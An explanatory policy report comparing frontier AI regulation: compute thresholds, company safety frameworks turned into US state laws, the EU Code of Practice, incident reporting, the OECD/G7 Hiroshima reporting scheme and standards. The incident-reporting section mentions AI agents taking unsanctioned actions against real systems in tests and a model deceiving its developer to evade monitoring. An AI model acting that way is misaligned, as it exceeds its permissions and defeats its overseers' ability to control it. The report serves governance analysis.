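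The clearest statement of borrowing comes from South Korea. In announcing its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ in view of overseas trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The federal order had been revoked almost ten months earlier, but California had just enacted the same threshold, and the ministry cited California's law in a note. The note also gave the EU's figure, so the ministry knew about both thresholds and chose the one that covers fewer models. It narrowed coverage further by requiring systems to also meet conditions on how advanced their technology is and how much risk they pose.

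An article from the privacy association IAPP describes this choice as part of a deliberate effort to narrow the law's scope. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model yet met the standard. But Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok-3's compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would meet the compute part of the standard.

### A worked example

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is:

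training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs:

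6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Rule | Line | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Below the line |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model |
| South Korea's decree | 10²⁶, plus two other conditions | Below the line |

The example is realistic. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has almost the same number of parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

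Without changing the model's size, the developer could cross California's line by training on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, or by spending another 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below every line in the table.

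### What the lines catch, and what they miss

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries through mid-2025. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so both totals must now be higher.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with wide ranges around both. In April 2025, only about one in fifteen of the models above the EU's threshold was also above California's. On these forecasts, it would be about one in two. The tenfold difference between the thresholds mattered a great deal when governments set them, but it would then matter mainly to companies behind the frontier, because new frontier models would exceed both.

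Outsiders can't make these counts precisely. Where developers disclose little, Epoch infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch found another 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ but could not rule out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators depend on figures that the companies report themselves.

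Even an exact figure may be a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms give developers more capability for the same compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can replace training with *inference*, the computing a model does when it answers. In a hypothetical case, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it reasons for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's counted inference.

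These objections are strong against using compute as the only test, but weaker against using it as a first filter, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises and the EU roughly does. Compute has an advantage that is hard to replace, because developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. California's legislature evidently had this in mind when it wrote SB 53, which directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute lets developers know in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

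The federal government has abandoned the order that introduced the numerical threshold, but California, New York and South Korea still use that number. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead asks agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmarking process. Companies take part voluntarily.

### From company policy to statute

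AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any government required them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability, matched each to a set of safeguards, and committed the company to pausing if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework*, which scored models on several kinds of risk and ruled out releasing those that still scored too high after safety measures. Both documents rely on conditional promises: if tests show a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further.

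Governments first took up the idea as a pledge. At the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American, but others came from Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. The companies set their own levels and faced no penalty for missing the deadline or breaking the promise.

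The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turned the framework into a detailed procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, which a signatory carries out roughly in this order:

1. *Write the framework.* The developer describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible, and what will prompt a new assessment. It gives the document to the European Commission's AI Office and keeps it up to date.
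2. *Identify the risks.* Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others.
3. *Analyse them.* It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a qualitative score. Outside evaluators normally take part, and monitoring continues after release.
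4. *Decide whether the risks are acceptable.* The developer compares the results with criteria it set in its framework. If the risks are too high, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add protections, and then assess it again.
5. *Protect people and the model.* Safety measures, such as filters on dangerous requests, reduce harm from use. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
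6. *Report to the AI Office.* Before release, the developer sends a Model Report that sets out its results and its reasons for going ahead.
7. *Maintain the system.* It assigns responsibility to named parts of the company, reports serious incidents and keeps records.

California's version is shorter and relies more on public disclosure. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its protections against theft, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that it uses only in-house. The considerable overlap with the Code doesn't show that the Code was the source. In its findings, the legislature credits a state working group of experts and mentions no foreign law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also traces key elements of SB 53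 to that group's report. The features that the two texts share could have come from the companies' policies.

Legislators openly acknowledged that ancestry. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature repeated the sentence almost word for word. It also kept the ten topics but tightened the wording slightly. A Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it.

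### When regulated companies write the first version

Companies that already had a framework could adapt to these laws fairly easily. The laws require more of companies that had none or had a vague one, which is useful if the aim is to set a minimum safety standard. Starting from the companies' documents was also practical, because in 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies had experience testing frontier models. A legislature that invented its own procedure could easily have required tests that nobody knew how to run.

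The drawback is that the company still decides how much risk is too much. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Even the EU's Code, which is much more demanding about procedure, lets developers set their own acceptance criteria, although the AI Office can question them.

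New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for later failures. This gives developers a reason to set loose limits, since missing a strict one breaks the law. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change. The main check is publicity, since researchers, journalists and customers can compare companies' promises, and the law forbids materially false statements about those promises.

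The laws strengthen the Seoul pledge because a company that writes the promise not to deploy a dangerous model into its framework can now be held to it in court. But they also weaken the pledge by not requiring that promise. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy.

The New York legislature's original RAISE bill prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her official objection, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*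 (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final act keeps some of New York's own provisions, but convergence on California's law removed the ban on deployment, the one rule that would have let a court, rather than the developer, judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

The companies influenced these laws because they had already established what a safety rule for frontier models would look like, but that does not mean they dictated them. The California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as SB 53's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, was stricter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). When he signed SB 53 a year later, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's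 SB 53*.

### Incident reporting

On incident reporting, New York borrowed heavily from California, while the EU and California hardly resemble each other.

| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California |
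| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from establishing, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Who receives it | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent risk |

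The EU column describes the duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk applications report to national authorities instead, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains.

The categories differ because the two laws have different starting points. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU starts with the interests it wants to protect, such as health and fundamental rights, and considers whether an AI system has damaged them. California starts with catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving particular conduct, such as help with a weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. The EU has no separate category of this kind. A Californian "critical safety incident" may fall under the EU's "serious incidents",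 its "systemic risks" or both.

Because of this mismatch, an incident may be reportable in one jurisdiction but not in another. If a model's advice contributes to one person's death, that can be a serious incident in the EU, and a signatory of the Code has ten days to report it. In California it would normally not be reportable, because nobody lost control of the model and one death falls far short of a catastrophe. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet hurt anyone, the Code requires a report within five days, while California and New York require one only once the theft has led to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring but causes no harm, the two states require a report if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The EU's definition covers only events that have already led to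 harm, so it would not require a report.

So neither regime is simply stricter than the other, and a developer can't use one set of criteria for both.

New York's casualty threshold shows that it borrowed from California. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), New York's original bill tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. An early draft of California's SB 53 also used 100 deaths. California changed its figure to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and New York's final text has the same figure and the same four triggers.

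New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, by contrast, came from the legislature's own bill. Hochul proposed replacing it with California's 15 days and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislative leaders won back the 72 hours and the duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The EU's cybersecurity directive also requires notification within 72 hours, but so do many rules on data breaches, so the match doesn't prove foreign influence. Because the two states define incidents identically, any developer that operates in both will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

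Gomez and colleagues also found gaps that the EU and California share. Both define an incident as a single event, so developers may not have to report ten small incidents with a common cause, even if together they point to a serious problem. Neither regime combines reports from different developers to look for such patterns, and neither generally requires developers to report near misses. Under the Code, a company can include information about near misses in the updates to its framework or Model Report that it sends the AI Office, but the company judges whether they are important enough to include.

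Near misses are already happening. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during ten test runs. Under both the EU's definition and California's, a developer would have to report such an event only if it caused one of the listed harms or involved dangerous deception of the developer.

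## What have the OECD and the G7 Hiroshima process achieved?

Frontier AI laws took their numbers and procedures mainly from a US executive order, company policies and one another, while international bodies contributed more general material. The OECD wrote a definition of an AI system that several of the laws use. The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan launched during its 2023 presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers and a voluntary scheme under which companies publish reports on how they manage risk.

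### One definition in several laws

The OECD adopted its non-binding AI Principles in May 2019. They consist of five principles for anyone who builds or operates AI, covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability, and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding. A month later, G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

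The influence of the OECD's definition of an AI system is easier to trace. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the EU and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, finished their own texts within a year.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
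| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Is "content" a listed output? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on environments | "influencing" | "can influence" | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Same as OECD 2023 |

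The convention's drafters acknowledged in their explanatory report that they took the definition from the OECD's 2023 revision. The EU text combines a phrase about autonomy from the OECD's 2019 wording, which the OECD dropped in 2023, with a phrase about objectives that matches the 2023 wording. The European Parliament had already combined the two phrases in its negotiating position of June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted its revision. Many of the same governments were working on both texts at the time, so each text probably influenced the other.

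The wording has also reached American law. California's SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs.

A common definition saves companies from arguing in each jurisdiction about whether a product counts as AI. It doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from others, since a spam filter also infers outputs from inputs. To target frontier developers, the EU and California each had to add a second definition with a compute threshold. The definition they borrowed from the OECD limits which systems their rules can cover, but the duties come from elsewhere.

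### Why a binding treaty doesn't bind model developers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but Schwab and colleagues concluded that signing it imposes no duty aimed at general-purpose AI models.

The treaty binds governments, which promise to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private companies, each government may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. A frontier developer that sells a chatbot to the public is in this second group, so its duties depend on its own government's choice.

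The treaty also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Much of what worries people about frontier models, such as dangerous capabilities that emerge in training or models that developers use only in-house, may therefore be outside its scope. The treaty has no separate category for general-purpose models. It requires governments to make sure AI risks are assessed and reduced in proportion to their severity and probability, but it doesn't specify any test, threshold or deadline.

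The treaty let governments choose whether to cover companies, so those that didn't want to could still sign. This is roughly what one would expect when each negotiator holds a veto. The EU plans to implement the treaty through the AI Act, so developers' duties in Europe still come from the Act.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 published its code of conduct on 30 October 2023, the same day that President Biden signed his executive order. It asks organisations that develop advanced AI systems to take eleven actions:

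1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
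7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research on safety and social risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and poor health.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first six address many of the topics that safety frameworks and incident-reporting laws later covered. But the code is far less exact. It has no compute threshold or reporting deadline, and it doesn't specify a test result at which a developer must stop.

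In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers committed to monitoring how companies apply the code. They gave the job to the OECD, which ran a pilot that summer and launched a reporting framework in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the framework's questionnaire, which has 39 open-ended questions under seven themes: risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, content authentication, safety research, and wider human interests.

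An organisation answers the questions and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the first round's rules, the OECD then checked whether the organisation was based in an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question, and had provided working links. It did not assess the substance of the answers. It published the report in full and listed the organisation on its website, with a notice that the listing was not a certification. The OECD may remove an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its report, but since staff don't verify the answers, someone else would normally have to discover the discrepancy.

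The scheme covers ordinary AI systems as well as advanced ones, despite the code's title. As Bogen and colleagues note, the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which is essentially its definition of any AI system. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported in both rounds, alongside OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The first round of reports

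Published counts of first-round reports range from 19 to 25 because reports kept arriving. The OECD released 19 in spring 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted a twentieth in time for the OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Reports from Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Milestone brought the total to 24, the set that Bogen and colleagues studied in late November. The twenty-fifth, from the Indian company Infosys, is dated 29 December in the OECD's list.

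Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports and earlier analyses of them, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed companies, civil society groups and some of the framework's designers. The survey drew 110 responses, mostly to open-ended questions. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey can't show how common an opinion is. About half the respondents knew of the framework without knowing it in detail, and awareness in the wider industry is probably lower. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services.

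Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as *deployers*, organisations that put AI systems to use, while the rest took other approaches. It can therefore be hard to compare how thoroughly two companies test their models, because one may describe a specific model while the other describes company-wide practices.

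The wording of the questions made this worse, because many asked whether an organisation did something, so it could confirm that it had, say, a privacy policy without explaining what the policy required. Most reports did not separate measures already in place from plans and pilots. Organisations described *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but seldom gave error rates or other figures that would show how well their safeguards worked.

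Developers of the large models that other companies build on had the most to disclose, but some were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers with links to documents they had already published. Links make a poor record because a company can change the linked page, and readers then can't tell what it originally promised.

### Version 2.0

The OECD tried to fix some of these problems in version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, and the form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers. It also asks about AI agents.

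Tick boxes and direct questions make answers easier to count. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Russo and Choi report that 26 of the 31 organisations in the first batch build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. That finding is useful because the harm an agent can cause depends heavily on what it is connected to. However, it is based only on what organisations wrote about themselves, and some may follow practices they did not mention.

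The new version also shifts the scheme's focus away from the frontier. The OECD (2026) announced that the revisions would extend the scheme's reach "beyond large model developers" and help small and medium-sized companies in particular. The 31 reports submitted between June and September include nine from France, seven from Japan and six from the United States. No French organisation had reported in the first round, but France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Similarly, Japan started the Hiroshima process, and its companies filed the most reports in the first round. This suggests that companies respond to encouragement from their own governments, although a few dozen reports are too few to prove it.

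At the launch, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. By the end of November, roughly two in five had done so, and four smaller organisations had joined the first 31. Those that pledged but have not reported can still file, and the OECD will include reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

### Which frontier developers took part

The OECD's list as of 30 November 2026 lets us compare the two rounds for the companies that matter most to frontier safety. The comparison includes Mistral AI and Cohere as the nearest contenders from outside the United States and China.

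| Developer | First round (2025) | Second round (to 30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Probably reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report yet |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |
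| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No report | No report |

xAI is conspicuously absent, given the scale of Grok-3. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, by contrast, cannot report from their home country. To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body now merged with the OECD's AI work), or that has adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation. China, one of the two leading countries in AI, meets none of these conditions.

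Bogen and colleagues also found that the rules shut out organisations from 13 countries whose governments belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group, a set of states that support the process. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, which has ambitious AI developers. The group has since grown to 69 countries and the EU. Its size reflects diplomatic support, not the number of places where developers report.

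### How far the questions match EU law

A company that already complies with EU law has done much of the work for a Hiroshima report. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, OECD, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the questions concern requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58 percent of those show strong or partial alignment.

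The second percentage applies only to the questions within the first, so the share of all questions with strong or partial alignment is:

0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464, or about 46 percent

About 46 percent of the questions align at least partly with EU requirements, another 34 percent address something the EU covers but align less well, and 20 percent fall outside the EU regime. Quoting only the combined 80 percent would considerably overstate the match.

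The mapping also shows only how many Hiroshima questions have a counterpart in EU law, not how many EU duties a Hiroshima report would satisfy. Ségerie and Salter point out that a signatory of the Code of Practice can reuse its evidence to answer the questionnaire. But a company that has only answered the questionnaire may be far from compliance, because the Code requires signatories to carry out assessments and submit them to a regulator, while the questionnaire asks companies only to describe whatever they do. Counting questions also gives a question about social benefits the same weight as one about catastrophic risk.

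Anyone can read the Hiroshima reports, which is one advantage they have over much of the EU's paperwork. The Model Reports that developers prepare under the Code, for example, go to the AI Office.

### Shared practice without a minimum

Supporters of voluntary reporting expect it to improve companies' habits over time. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which draws on the first 20 reports, several participants said that writing a report had unexpectedly clarified who was responsible for what and got engineers, lawyers and executives to talk to one another. Companies could also compare themselves with their peers. Bogen and colleagues add that business customers could use the reports to choose a supplier, and that common questions may lead companies towards common terms and tests. A voluntary scheme can also start quickly and operate in countries that have no binding law on general-purpose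 AI. In Japan, where companies reportedly heed official guidance, it may influence them more than its legal status suggests.

This evidence comes largely from organisations that chose to take part, and they had reason to speak well of the exercise. It is also weakest for frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before the OECD piloted its questionnaire, so their reports mostly described policies they already had. The effect could be larger on a mid-sized company that had never written down who could stop a risky release. Sixteen organisations, if Google is among them, have now reported in both rounds. Comparing their answers might show whether anything changed, though the new format will make this harder, and different answers wouldn't prove that the organisations had changed what they do.

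The scheme meets neither part of the definition of a safety floor, because it imposes no duty and several of the most important developers do not take part. A developer can satisfy the OECD by answering the question about capability thresholds, even if its answer is that it has none.

Making the scheme stricter would be difficult while it remains voluntary. According to the OECD, participants strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The objection has some merit, because a developer that admits a failed safeguard would look worse than one that describes its policies in general terms. But Bogen and colleagues also point out that a careful company gains little reputation by reporting if readers can't tell good practice from bad. The companies with the weakest practices have the most to lose from comparison,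 and any of them can leave, which gives them something close to the veto that the least willing government has in a negotiation.

Bogen and colleagues propose several ways to address this, including minimum expectations for each answer, disclosure of which parts an outside auditor has checked, and credit for good reports in government procurement. Procurement looks the most promising for frontier developers, because those that stayed out would be at a disadvantage when bidding for government contracts. It would work only if officials read the reports critically and someone did the verification that the OECD has declined to do.

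### The G7's statement of October 2026

The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, and the French chair then issued a statement on the security of frontier AI models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (Akinai (春夏冬), 2026) describes in detail the provisional translation published by Japan's communications ministry. The statement covers two groups of risks: cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

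The chair reported that members' jurisdictions were converging on several approaches, and that members needed a coordinated way to understand risks and incidents and share information about them. The ministers favoured building on existing work, including the Hiroshima reports, technical standards bodies and an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They also considered a high-level group to link the G7's separate channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, which could help if a serious development at the frontier affected all four areas at once. According to Akinai, the group was one of several options, and the ministers did not decide to create it.

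The statement's passage on developers closely follows the first action of the 2023 code, in which the G7 asked developers to take appropriate measures to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout the life of a model, including before and during its release. In the statement three years later, the chair instead recorded that ministers had discussed measures developers could take.

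## What do technical standards bodies add?

Technical standards bodies supply detail that laws leave out, and the G7's ministers wanted to build on their work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. They define a *standard* as a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use that experts settle by consensus and a recognised body approves. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

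### From a broad duty to a test

The EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Nobody can test a product against that requirement until someone decides what to measure, how to measure it and which result is good enough.

The four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to check hiring, answers all three questions. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. Suppose a system shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women. The ratio is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76, so the system fails. If it shortlisted 41 of every 100 women, the ratio would be 0.82 and the system would pass.

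Any auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the same data would get the same answer. But the rule's 80 percent threshold is a judgement about how much inequality to tolerate, and other countries have judged differently. One of the 50 experts on AI standards interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) said that a system following the rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

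### The EU route

Since 1985 the EU has confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. A *harmonised standard* is one that these bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

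1. *Request.* The Commission tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover. It first did this for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. *Drafting.* Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do this through their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). It draws on more than 1,000 experts in five working groups and the national standards bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
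3. *Enquiry and vote.* Anyone may comment on a finished draft, and the national standards bodies then vote on it.
4. *Review.* Commission officials compare the standard with the Act. Their checklist includes whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. If the standard falls short, the Commission can consider writing "common specifications" of its own.
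5. *Citation.* The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity* with the requirements it covers, so authorities that think the provider is breaking them have to prove it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

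JTC 21 fell well behind schedule. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also dropped the separate final vote for drafts that pass the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

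EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have, was the first standard to complete the route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. By then, EU lawmakers had eased the Act's demands on high-risk AI in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), giving late standards as one of their reasons.

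### Why frontier models have a code instead

No harmonised standard yet covers the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. The Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. Article 40 of the Act also allows it to request them for general-purpose models, but it has held back to test the Code of Practice first, as MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported. There is also little technical groundwork for such standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that work on robustness standards treated all neural networks alike and left general-purpose models largely uncovered.

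The Act lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption of conformity as "unique to harmonised standards". The AI Office ran a separate process to draft the Code, without a vote of national standards bodies or a citation in the Official Journal. Signing the Code therefore doesn't move the burden of proof to the AI Office.

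EN 18286 could still apply to a frontier developer that sells its own high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool. The standard would cover the developer's duties for that product, while the developer's duties for the underlying model would still fall under the Code.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard that companies cite most often. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has such a system and follows it. Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic among the standard's users.

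The company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. The auditor examines how the company manages AI and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. For this reason, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns companies that a certificate does not mean they comply with the AI Act.

Large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable. ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both committees told the group that ISO's definition would have let companies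 balance human rights against profit. JTC 21 went through the ISO text line by line and kept the parts that fitted.

The main American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for it. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* means assigning responsibility and setting policy, *map* means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, *measure* means testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* means deciding what to do about them. NIST expressly lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

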